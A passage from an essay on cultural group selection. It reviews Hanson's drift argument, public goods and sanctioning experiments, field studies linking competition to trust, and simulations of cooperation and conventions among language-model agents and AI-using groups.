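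The Amish show that an insular people can produce its own variety. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and none dissolved. They say they found settlements partly to resolve conflicts over church matters or leadership. But these settlements share most of their norms, and if none fail, selection among them can work only through differences in growth.

The same essay doubts that a smaller population would end innovation. Boyd and Richerson, whose work Hanson builds on, think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress much less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, wrote that his own results "are not a forecast". Hanson accepted that cheap AI with human-level abilities could keep innovation going, but doubted that it would arrive in time.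 The essay finds that too pessimistic, and I agree, given how fast AI has improved. But such AI would not stop the drift in norms, which is the deeper part of Hanson's argument.

### Whose problem is it?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* makes the more basic objection that if the Amish replace a liberal society that has too few children, selection between cultures is working as Hanson says it should. His stated worries are that the world would become less liberal and lose much of what people now create. Those are good reasons to worry, but they come from the values of the losing culture, not from the theory of cultural evolution.

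Hanson answers that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This is true, but it only makes survival a condition for achieving other things and doesn't establish which things are worth achieving. Someone who values free inquiry gains little from descendants who survive by giving it up. Hanson could still persuade that person to look for changes that would raise birth rates without restricting free inquiry.

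High retention also does not necessarily mean that a way of life is good. People may stay because they are happy, since the Amish and the Haredim both offer close families and a lot of mutual help, but they may also stay because leaving is hard. Former Haredi men often left school with little mathematics or English, and 58% of those with jobs do low-skilled work, compared with 33% of men who are still Haredi. A group that taught its children less about the outside world could raise its retention, and so its growth, without making anyone's life better.

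## Experiments with people

Migration, imitation and contests between groups can work much faster than births, so researchers can test parts of these processes on volunteers. Unlike historians, they can also give similar people different rules and compare the results.

### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. In one version, four strangers each receive 20 units of money and privately decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed.

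Suppose three players put in everything and the fourth puts in nothing. The pot of 60 doubles to 120, and each player gets 30 from it. The three contributors end up with 30 each, and the free rider, who also kept 20, ends up with 50. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 40, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Each unit put in the pot becomes two units for the group but returns only half a unit to its contributor. A player who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do.

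Real players usually give something at first and less as the rounds go by. Researchers disagree about why. Some players may just be slow to learn that giving costs them money. Others may be following something like a norm, giving only as long as their partners do.

### Choosing between institutions

In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose the rules they played under. They put 84 people into seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined one of two institutions and played a public goods game with its other members. Players had 20 tokens each, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6.

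Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one institution, the round ended there. In the other, members saw what each person had contributed and could use their tokens to reward or punish. Each token spent on reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from another member. If all 12 players are in this institution, a player who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens ends up about 17 tokens ahead. Six others can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment.

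| | Sanctions, first round | Sanctions, last round | No sanctions, first round | No sanctions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players | 37% | 93% | 63% | 7% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings | 39.2 | 51.4 | 44.3 | 41.9 |

Early on, members of the institution with sanctions earned less than the people outside, although they contributed more. By the last round, they earned almost the maximum possible average of 52. Judging by the payoffs, sanctions cost the average member between 8 and 9 tokens in the first round and about 0.2 in the last. This matches what Boyd, Gintis and colleagues predicted, that punishers lose little once almost everyone cooperates.

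People who join an institution may differ from those who stay out. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of such experiments, calls this a selection effect and separates it from the effect of the institution itself. Selection could explain much of the gap in contributions in the first round, but not the later rise in the overall average from about 9 tokens to about 18. The same 84 people took part throughout, and sorting them differently would not change their overall average, so many of them must have changed their behaviour.

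Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The result met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the laboratories. In Warsaw and Oxford, members of the institution with sanctions didn't earn significantly more in the last round than members of the one without. Movement between institutions was also weakest in Oxford, where the share of people choosing sanctions rose only from 57% to 64%.

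The replication supports the claim that an institution with sanctions can keep its members and make them richer. It is weaker evidence that people start out disliking sanctions and are then won over, because in all seven laboratories more than half of the players chose sanctions in the first round, before they had experienced either institution. Lo Iacono and colleagues caution that the result might change if punishing were more expensive or groups were larger, and that the players had no third option, such as a central authority.

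People don't always choose the rules under which they cooperate most. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory*, Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues (2025) recruited 310 people online to play simple two-person games that differed in efficiency, fairness and stability. Efficient games paid twice as much, fair games offered both players the same total across all outcomes, and stable games had a single Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Each participant played two games six times and then chose one to play again.

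When the alternative was a game that was neither efficient, fair nor stable, 86% chose the efficient game, 55% the fair one and 43% the stable one. Yet the cooperation rate was 94% in the stable game, 56% in the efficient game and 49% in the alternative.

The preference for efficiency is unsurprising because participants received bonuses based on their payoffs. The other preferences are uncertain because only about 25 people made each comparison, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that six plays gave participants too little experience to judge. They describe the experiment as support for a mechanism of cultural group selection, but also write that the results don't support the idea that individual choices select group-beneficial institutions. The second conclusion fits their data better. Players in the 2006 experiment had 30 rounds and could compare average earnings in both institutions. Without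 such information, people may move towards visible wealth and overlook the rules that make others cooperate.

### Contests between groups

Competition can also change behaviour while everyone stays in place. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) had 192 Finnish students play ten rounds of the four-person game described above and ten rounds of a version with a contest. They reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could build a reputation or take revenge.

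In the contest, they paired groups at random and compared their total earnings. The richer group received twice the difference, and the poorer group lost the same amount. If everyone in one group gives 20 and nobody in the other gives anything, the first group earns 160 and the second earns 80. The first group then takes 160 from the second, so its members end up with 80 each, while each member of the second group owes 20.

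A player still lost half a unit on each unit contributed but got half a unit back through the contest, so there was no financial reason to give more or less. Players contributed about 13 units per round on average, compared with about 5 without the contest. Contributions fell over the ten rounds in the ordinary game but stayed nearly constant in the contest. Players in the contest also saw their group members more as collaborators and reported more anger at those who gave less than they did.

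Average earnings over ten rounds rose from 251 to 333 units, but only because the contest moved money between groups without destroying any. The gain was about 8 units per player per round. If the contest had destroyed more than that and players had behaved the same way, they would have earned less than with no contest. Puurtinen and Mappes acknowledge that real conflicts can harm both sides.

Rivalry between groups may increase giving even without a prize. In Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), *The Inter-Group Comparison*, players gave more when they could compare their group with another whose results did not affect theirs, and overall earnings rose. Böhm and Rockenbach contrast this with earlier experiments on conflict, in which cooperation within groups increased but people as a whole were worse off.

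In these contests, the experimenters changed the rewards for cooperating, and people cooperated more. This isn't group selection in the strict sense, because no group disappeared and nobody copied a winner's norms. Competition can therefore raise cooperation within minutes, before it eliminates any group.

### Competition between firms

Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, looked for the same effect among competing firms. Firms need employees to do things that help the firm but leave the employees somewhat worse off, and firms whose employees don't do this may lose business or close. The researchers measured cooperation with a survey question about whether people can generally be trusted. Earlier laboratory work had linked answers to both people's own trustworthiness and their beliefs about others.

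A manuscript version of the study, *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*, describes four tests, each meant to address an objection to the previous one.

The first compared 614 American workers in different industries. In industries where the 50 largest firms' share of sales was ten percentage points lower, the share of workers who said that people can be trusted was about two percentage points higher. But people who trust others may prefer to work in those industries.

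The second test used a change that workers didn't choose. From the mid-1970s, American states began to let in banks from other states, at different dates. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust was not rising before the reforms and changed little in the first three years after them, then started to rise. Francois and colleagues estimate an increase of 1.6 percentage points a year, after allowing for national changes and each state's existing trend. The delay and the staggered dates make coincidence less likely. Still, easier credit can have many effects, and people may have become more trusting because they could get a loan or a better job.

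The third test followed 6,447 German workers over five-year periods. Workers tended to become more trusting when they moved to a more competitive industry and less trusting when they moved to a less competitive one. Those who stayed in their industry barely changed on average. Differences in income didn't explain the pattern, and people whose trust had recently risen weren't more likely to move to competitive industries. This is the strongest of the three field tests because it compares people with their earlier selves. But the workers weren't assigned to their new jobs at random, and something else about those jobs could have changed their views.

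The fourth test was an experiment in Paris that randomly assigned some players to face competition. Each player in a pair could put up to 10 euros into a pot, which grew by half before they shared it. They changed partners after each of 19 rounds. In the competitive version, a pair received its pot only if it contributed at least as much as a rival pair.

Under this rule, if all four players contribute 10 euros, each gets 15. A player who holds back one euro loses the pair's whole pot and ends up with only that euro. Contributing everything is therefore the best choice for a selfish player who expects the others to do so. If nobody else contributes, giving nothing is still best, so competition turns the dilemma into a game with several stable outcomes.

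Median contributions stayed above 6 euros for most of the competitive version, while in the ordinary version they started at about 2 euros and fell below 1. Afterwards, 67% of the players who had faced competition gave a trusting answer to the survey question, compared with 51% of the others.

Handley and Mathew, in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, call this research the most direct support for cultural group selection so far. It is good evidence that competition raises trust, but much weaker evidence that selection between firms is responsible. Trust rose in the Paris experiment even though no pair went out of business, so it could rise in real firms without selection too. Managers in a competitive industry may reward teamwork because they fear losing customers, and employees may become more trusting as their colleagues cooperate. To show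 selection, researchers would have to find that firms with less cooperative staff shrink or close more often, or that other firms copy the more cooperative ones.

The kind of competition probably also matters. Survey respondents answered questions about people in general, including those who work for rivals. Firms mostly compete for customers under laws that forbid them to rob each other, so these results are weak evidence about whether groups that fight would come to trust outsiders.

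### Repeated dealings and rival groups

Pinker and Henrich disagreed about whether kindness to strangers comes from habits formed in small groups, where people meet repeatedly, or from competition between groups. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations and found that neither works reliably alone, but the two together often do.

In their model, two players each start with one unit. The first gives the second any part of it, and the amount doubles on the way. The second then does the same in return. If both give everything, each ends up with 2, and if neither gives anything, each keeps 1. When the pair plays repeatedly with new money each time, players respond to their partner's latest gift in one of several ways:

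- Escalating players give more than they received, until both partners give everything.
- De-escalating players give less than they received, until neither gives anything.
- Ambiguous players give more than they received after a small gift and less after a large one.

Earlier models generally left out ambiguous players, but these players cause cooperation to collapse. Suppose strict escalators respond to a gift of *x* with 0.25 + 0.75*x*, generous escalators with 0.75 + 0.25*x*, and ambiguous players with 0.3 + 0.4*x*. De-escalators return half of what they receive. The table shows what a rare newcomer earns per round once the gifts have stopped changing.

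| Newcomer | Everyone else | Newcomer earns | Others earn with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Strict escalators | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| Ambiguous | Generous escalators | 2.17 | 2.00 |
| De-escalating | Ambiguous players | 1.56 | 1.50 |

Strict and generous escalators earn the same while everyone cooperates fully, so selection doesn't stop the population from drifting towards generosity. Ambiguous players can then invade, and de-escalators can replace them. In the end nobody gives anything, and everyone earns 1.

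When people met only once, competition between groups also failed to sustain cooperation in most of the simulations. It succeeded only when few people migrated, the richer group was very likely to win, and people migrated before they played. If they migrated afterwards, they took the gains from cooperation with them, so their old group had less wealth to compete with.

In the combined model, repeated dealings make cooperation possible, and competition then favours the groups where cooperation hasn't yet collapsed. This is equilibrium selection, as in Boyd and Richerson's models of stable norms. Efferson and colleagues call the result super-additive because cooperation is often far higher than the sum of the two separate effects. The groups didn't have to be very different, since only 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies lay between them. The result held in many but not all of the conditions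 they tried, and other researchers have since adapted the idea to language-model agents.

The model also predicts that people will start with large gifts and escalate with members of their own group, but start with small gifts and de-escalate with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues tested this among the Ngenika and Perepka, two farming peoples who live about 30 km apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The reported statistics suggest that roughly 70 pairs took part.

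Each player received 5 kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer. The first player could send any whole number of kina to the second, and the experimenter doubled it. The second player stated in advance how much to return for each possible gift. Players knew only whether their partner was Ngenika or Perepka, and each pair played once.

The results matched the prediction. First players sent more to members of their own group. Second players returned more than they had received when the first player was from their own group, and less when the first player was an outsider, though they gave more back to outsiders who had sent more. This cautious reciprocity is milder than the hostility in Choi and Bowles's model, but the game gave players no way to attack anyone, so it couldn't have shown whether they were willing to.

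Efferson and colleagues conclude that human social motives evolved under both influences. The experiment is consistent with that history but can't confirm it. People may instead trust their own group because they know its norms, expect its members to gossip, or have dealt little with outsiders. The researchers ruled out two alternatives, but both were versions of their own model, and two peoples in one region are a small sample.

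### Living with war

Nobody among the Ngenika or Perepka remembered any hostilities between the two peoples, so a recent war between them can't explain why they favoured their own side. Frequent war may still strengthen such favouritism. Handley and Mathew's Kenyan study can't settle this, because all four of its herding peoples take part in raiding, leaving no peaceful group for comparison.

Even so, the herders often approved of sharing relief food with outsiders or helping them get to hospital. Handley and Mathew suggest that these cases may arouse the most sympathy, or that the norms may come from the Kenyan state, which provides such services. If the second explanation is right, a larger political community can widen cooperation among peoples who still raid each other.

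To find out whether exposure to war raises cooperation, researchers need to compare people from the same society who experienced different amounts of violence. They also need to measure separately how these people treat their own side and how they treat outsiders. People who give more to their own group may have become kinder to everyone or more hostile to the enemy, and these changes have very different consequences for the next war.

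### Hours and generations

An afternoon's experiment can test whether people respond to incentives and institutions as the models assume, but it is much less able to show whether a norm would last. By the end of the 2006 experiment, sanctions cost so little that players had almost no reason to stop punishing. Its thirty rounds were too few to reveal the slow loss of punishers in the model by Boyd, Gintis and colleagues.

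Laboratories also make migration unusually easy. Players could change institutions freely, and nobody could refuse to let them in. Real migrants may leave behind land, relatives and a language, and the host society may turn them away. The rise from 37% to 93% therefore shows how attractive an institution can be when people are free to choose it, but is weak evidence of how fast it would spread between countries.

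Players also arrive with norms they learned elsewhere. In the original experiment, only 37% chose sanctions at first, while 53% to 69% did in the seven replications, although the instructions were the same apart from translation. Chance and the players' earlier experience of rules and punishment may each explain some of that difference. Similarly, the Ngenika and Perepka showed in a single round how they had already learned to treat strangers. Their choices are evidence of what earlier generations passed on, but several different histories could have produced them.

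## Simulations of AI agents and of groups that use AI

Computer simulations, unlike laboratory experiments, can run for many generations. Since at least 2023, researchers have built simulated societies of language-model agents. These are programs in which a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, reads a description of its situation, called a prompt, and chooses each action. Their behaviour is richer than that of agents in older simulations, which follow simple fixed rules, but this also makes it harder to tell why a norm spreads among them.

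### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had societies of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Agents swap roles in the next round, and no two meet twice, so a donor can't expect repayment from the recipient. But donors see how much the recipient gave in the previous round, and can refuse to give to an agent that gave little.

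After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and then wrote their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran five societies for each of three models. All agents in a society used the same model.

In the best runs, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with thousands of units per agent and societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents with hundreds. GPT-4o societies never averaged more than about 40. Because gifts double, these gaps exaggerate how much the models differed in generosity. If everybody always gives 20%, the average agent ends with 37 units. If everybody gives 50%, the average is 394, and at 80% it is about 5,400. Giving a share four times as large, 80% instead of 20%, makes the average agent almost 150 times as rich.

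Three of the five Claude societies became cooperative. Their agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two societies that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs to start above some threshold, as in Boyd and Richerson's models of stable norms, though five runs are too few to locate one.

In another version, donors could punish a recipient by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude agents did this in only 0.06% of encounters, and their societies became richer. Gemini agents did it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

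It is unclear how much of the change between generations came from selection. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read in the best Claude run, and often less generous in the best GPT-4o run. Claude may have made the advice more generous as it rewrote it, and GPT-4o less generous, much as Nettle's singers simplified songs regardless of what their teachers sang. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Any selection that did occur was among individuals, because the societies never competed with each other.

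### Selection that the agents don't know about

A later experiment included a control for this problem. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

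In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of one) they wrote. An agent that wrote the starting average of 309 tokens would go bankrupt in the fifth round. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, and the model wrote its instructions by varying those of a successful agent. In a third version, new agents replaced two randomly chosen ones each round, and their instructions were varied copies of those of random survivors, so there was variation but no selection.

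| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, first round | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy also rose in the third version, where nothing was selected, so selection may not explain the whole rise from 37% to 94%. With ten runs, the rise without selection could be due to chance, or the model may tend to make instructions more thorough when it rewrites them. Selection clearly explains the fall to 10%, which goes against this tendency.

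The agents knew nothing about payments, fines or bankruptcy, and got no feedback, so they couldn't have been adjusting to the competition. In eight of the ten runs with charges for tokens, all the final instructions descended from those of a single founding agent. One surviving set of instructions included the line "Silence is mandatory".

Neither the charge nor the payment in that market depended on accuracy. Accuracy collapsed because agents that worked through a problem in writing were right more often but also used more tokens. Competing societies could similarly lose a value that isn't directly selected against, if it tends to accompany a practice that uses a lot of resources. However, the competitors in this experiment were individual agents rather than groups.

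### Teams that exist in the prompt

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) used rival groups of AI agents to test the theory of Efferson and colleagues that repeated dealings and competition between groups promote cooperation best in combination. Six agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each pair played several rounds, and either player could end the match early.

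In one tournament, agents had no teams and each tried to get the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three played only against each other for the highest team score. In the combined version, agents played team-mates as well as rivals and were prompted to aim for both the highest personal score and the highest team score. The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative.

| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Team-mates and rivals |
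|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined version. Agents cooperated more with team-mates than with rivals, though the difference was large for Phi-4 and small for Cogito. Cogito also did worst on questions about the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect that strategy explained little of its cooperation.

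The higher averages don't show that rivalry made agents kinder in general. In the combined version, 6 of the 15 matches were between team-mates. If Phi-4 agents cooperated with rivals only 13% of the time, as in the tournament without team-mates, a rate of about 88% with team-mates would account for the whole 43%. Cooperation in the first round of a match, when the opponent's identity was hidden, also rose for these two models, to about 40%. But two of an agent's five possible opponents were now team-mates, which gave it a good reason to risk cooperating. Every version had matches of several rounds, so none tested rivalry without repetition.

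No team disappeared in these tournaments, and nobody copied the winners. The agents changed their behaviour because their prompts mentioned teams and gave them a different goal. Similarly, the Finnish students gave more when their group faced a contest. The result shows how some models respond to rivalry, but not which norms would survive it. That response matters if companies or states tell their agents to beat a competitor.

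### Users who copy each other's assistants

People will probably choose AI assistants partly by asking friends what works. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of imitation, called payoff-biased imitation, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write strategies for three games, sometimes with a "Collective" instruction, such as to be altruistic, and sometimes with a "Selfish" one, such as to be opportunistic. The model then turned each strategy into computer code, so simulating hundreds of agents took little computation.

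The three games each lasted 20 rounds. The first was a public goods game in which contributions double. In the second, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes, and further contributions are wasted. In the third, players harvest a shared resource that grows back only if they leave enough of it.

The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. Users play in randomly formed groups of either 4 or 64, then compare their earnings with those of one other user. They copy that user's model and instruction with a probability of

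1 / (1 + *e*^−(other's payoff − own payoff))

A user copies an equally successful peer half the time. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so the chance of copying is at most 73%, when the user's payoff is 0 and the peer's is 1. Users also occasionally switch at random. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled from 0%, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 100%, the highest.

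| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, users converge on selfish instructions, and almost all the gains from cooperation disappear. Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why small groups do better. If half of all users give Collective instructions, about one in sixteen random groups of four consists entirely of such users, and its members do well enough that others copy them. A random group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of such users.

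Group selection can explain only part of why some Collective strategies lasted. Randomly formed groups have an *F*ST of about 1 divided by their size, or 0.25 for groups of four. In a public goods game that doubles contributions, the rule *b* × *F*ST > *c* requires an *F*ST above 0.5, so people who always contribute would lose ground even in groups of four. The Collective strategies that lasted were probably conditional, contributing only while enough others did. Many of the strategies that the models wrote were of this kind.

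Without selection, the random switches would keep Collective users at about half the population on average. Collective users slightly exceeded that share only in the shared-resource game. Much of what spread in that game was the choice of model, since 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split about equally between the two instructions. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies preserved the resource fairly well under either instruction.

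The same instruction can lead to different norms depending on the model. Groups made up entirely of Gemini's Selfish strategies still did well in the public goods game, while groups made up entirely of GPT's Selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. The study compares only one current model from each company, so it can't show whether newer models are more or less cooperative than older ones.

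### Foragers with fixed morals

Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are We Moral?*, asked which morals survive when agents can starve and have children. Their agents live in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers, where they can collect plants, hunt together, share food, send messages, rob and fight. Each agent has one of four moral types, which its children always inherit:

- Selfish agents care only about themselves.
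- Kin-focused agents also care about their relatives.
- Reciprocal agents care about anyone who has similar concern for others.
- Universal agents care about everyone, including the selfish.

Across 20 runs in four settings, universal and reciprocal agents survived most reliably, and selfish agents did badly. The winning type varied with the setting, which Ziheng and colleagues attribute mainly to the effort moral judgement takes. This effort would be greatest for reciprocal agents, because they have to work out who deserves their help. They also report that selfish agents tended to eliminate each other, and that the results held up with several language models.

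The design puts selfish agents at a disadvantage from the start. Newborns are weak and usually need food from a parent, but selfish agents are defined as having children and then neglecting them. Ziheng and colleagues needed a rule like this because a purely selfish agent would have no reason to reproduce, and they compare the selfish type to fish that lay many eggs and leave. Human children can't survive that way, so the simulation shows little about selfish people who look after their own families, who are closer to the kin-focused type.

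The prompt also tells each agent its moral type, so an agent that shares food is following instructions. The simulation tested which type would leave the most descendants. This is selection among family lines within one society, and no bands competed with each other.

### Larger groups, fewer differences

Selection between groups requires groups that differ from each other, and large groups of identical agents may not differ. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied conventions in which only agreement matters. Two agents meet at random, and each picks one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, and each remembers its last five meetings. After many meetings, the whole population almost always settles on one word.

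Flint and colleagues simulated populations of up to thousands of agents by measuring how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then having the agents draw from those probabilities. They used QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between the words "White" and "African", but 60% of groups of three settled on "African" as their convention. This rose to 72% of groups of 10, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. Small groups differ more from one another because a few early chance choices can determine which word a group adopts. In large groups these choices average out, and the outcome depends on how the model reacts to its own history.

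A group of AI agents can settle on a word its members initially liked less. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more usually settled on "gay". Testing a single agent would therefore give the wrong prediction about the group.

This study's results affect whether competition between groups could select some conventions over others, although its populations did not compete. If many large groups rely on the same model, they may independently arrive at the same conventions, so those conventions would survive whichever group won. Groups that use different models could differ more. For the pair "her" and "his", populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. In real groups, local rules and human members could also preserve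 differences that these simple simulations lack.

### Human groups that use AI

The clearest application of cultural group selection to AI is *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two ways people use AI. Someone who uses AI as a complement asks for suggestions and guidance but produces most of the work, for example by asking for an outline and then writing the essay. Someone who uses it as a substitute gives a brief instruction, such as a request for the whole essay, and lets the AI produce most of the work.

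Zhong and colleagues build on a model by Joseph Henrich of how skills accumulate. In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. If that person's skill is *zⱼ*, a learner's new skill is a random draw:

*z*′ ~ Gumbel(*zⱼ* − α, β)

A Gumbel distribution describes the best result of several attempts. It has a long upper tail, so a few learners do far better than the rest. Most learners fall short of the person they copy by an amount that depends on α, the typical learning error. When β, the spread of results, is large, some lucky or inventive learners surpass the person they copied, and the next generation learns from them.

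The model assumes that AI makes both numbers smaller. People make fewer errors, but their results become more alike. Substitution has the stronger effect on both. With *N* learners, two averages follow from the distribution:

- the average learner ends at *zⱼ* − α + 0.58β
- the best learner ends at *zⱼ* − α + β(0.58 + ln *N*)

The table gives these values for a group of 1,000 in which everyone uses AI in the same way and can learn from the best member. Without AI, α is 1 and β is 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, which the table follows, using AI as a complement lowers α by 20% and β by 5%, and using it as a substitute lowers both by half.

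| | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| Complement | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| Substitute | −0.36 | +1.37 |

The average substitute user does better than the average complement user, but the best skill in the group grows only half as fast. In a mixed group, everyone can learn from the best person, who is usually someone whose results vary more. Substitute users benefit from others' breakthroughs but produce few of their own, which is the free-rider problem again.

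People also copy each other's way of using AI. When person *i* meets person *k*, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−δ(*zₖ* − *zᵢ*)))

where δ sets how strongly skill matters. At the paper's value of 10, a person copies somebody who is 0.17 ahead, the average lead of substitute over complement users in the table, 85% of the time. If everyone can meet everyone, both uses of AI displace working without it, and substitution then displaces complement use. Zhong and colleagues find that substitution is the only stable outcome under their standard settings. Progress slows for everybody, but nobody gains by being the first to stop.

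### Why group boundaries change the result

The version with groups divides 1,000 people into three. At first, nobody in one group uses AI, 10% of another use it as a complement, and 10% of the third use it as a substitute. People learn skills only inside their group. They usually copy ways of using AI from their own group too, but sometimes from anyone in the population.

Using AI as a substitute gives an immediate advantage, whereas using it as a complement produces varied results, whose benefit takes generations to build up. When two populations each started with 10% AI users, the one with complement users overtook the one with substitute users after 18 generations. A strong group boundary gives complement users time to build this lead. When they later meet outsiders, they are so far ahead that the outsiders copy how they use AI. If the boundary is weak, substitution enters the group before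 the lead appears. But complete isolation would prevent the successful practice from spreading beyond the group where it began.

The paper is inconsistent about how strong the boundary has to be. It shows complement use taking over when 85% of encounters are within the group, but elsewhere says that this happens only above 90%. The lower figure comes from a single run and the higher one from 100 runs with different assumptions about AI, so both may be correct for their own case, but neither is a general threshold.

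Another problem with the example at 85% is that both uses of AI reduce learning error by 20%, although in the model, substitution is supposed to reduce it more. With equal reductions, complement users have a higher average as well as a wider spread. They should then do slightly better even in a mixed population, so there would be no conflict between what benefits individuals and what benefits the group for group selection to resolve. Yet in the paper, substitution takes over the mixed population with these values. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or the result of that run may be due to chance. The argument doesn't depend on this example, because the conflict does arise with the numbers in the table above and with those behind the 90% figure.

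The formula for the best learner also implies that substitution does more damage in large groups, because they have more chances of an exceptional result. With the same reductions, the best skill in a group of ten rises by 0.57 per generation with complement use and 0.22 with substitution, a gap of 0.35. In a group of 1,000, the gap is 1.39. The remark in the paper's supplement that larger populations leave more room for substitution is therefore mistaken.

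This is selection between groups in the broad sense, through imitation. But the result relies heavily on the rule that people can learn skills only within their own group, while they can copy habits of using AI from other groups. In reality, musicians and programmers can study the best work in the world. If everyone could learn from the leading group's best member, outsiders would share the group's gains without copying its habits, and the group would lose most of its advantage.

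No one in the model disapproves of substitution, so neither use of AI is a norm in the full sense. A school or profession that punished substitution could remove the advantage it gives individuals, and might then need much weaker boundaries. Zhong and colleagues instead recommend keeping organisations distinct and training more varied AI models.

They also acknowledge that the model has little empirical support. Several studies have found that people who use AI produce more similar work, but they measure this effect at one moment, and nobody has followed it over generations of learners. In the model, AI only helps people learn from other people. If AI systems make discoveries themselves, or let people try ideas much faster, substitution might not slow progress at all. The model also uses "better" to mean only more skilled, so a group that preserved its variety would pull ahead in writing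 fraudulent emails as readily as in medicine.

### What simulated agents can be evidence of

Language models are trained on human writing, including descriptions of these games and of how people play them. When a society of such agents becomes cooperative, it may be repeating what people have written about cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes note that a game may be over-represented in one model's training data and under-represented in another's, which could explain part of the difference between models. Training on modern text weakens the forager simulation in particular as evidence about human prehistory, because its agents have learned modern ideas about morality.

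The same objection matters less for predicting how AI agents themselves will behave, because deployed agents will have the same training. The main difficulty there is that models change quickly. The donor game study used models from 2024. The later studies include newer ones, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but none used the strongest models of 2026. They also used different games, so they don't show whether a current GPT model would still fail where GPT-4o did. Finding out would require successive versions of each model to play the same game with the same prompts.

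Most of these societies also consist of copies of one model. Real agents will come from several companies, work for people with different aims and sometimes be able to negotiate. Willis and colleagues mixed three models but allowed no communication, reputations or rules, which people usually rely on to cooperate in large groups. They present their result for groups of 64 as a warning about what imitation does without such institutions.

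None of the experiments with language-model agents has lasting groups that compete as groups. A direct test would start with many separate societies that have settled on different norms. Successful societies would replace others or be copied by them, and the agents would have no information about this process, as in the market experiment. In a control version, researchers would randomly choose which societies are copied. If a norm spread in the first version but not in the second, selection between groups would be the likely cause. Researchers could then vary how many agents move between societies. In the mathematical models, this often determines whether a norm survives when it puts the individuals who follow it at a disadvantage.

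## Which values would survive among self-governing communities with advanced AI

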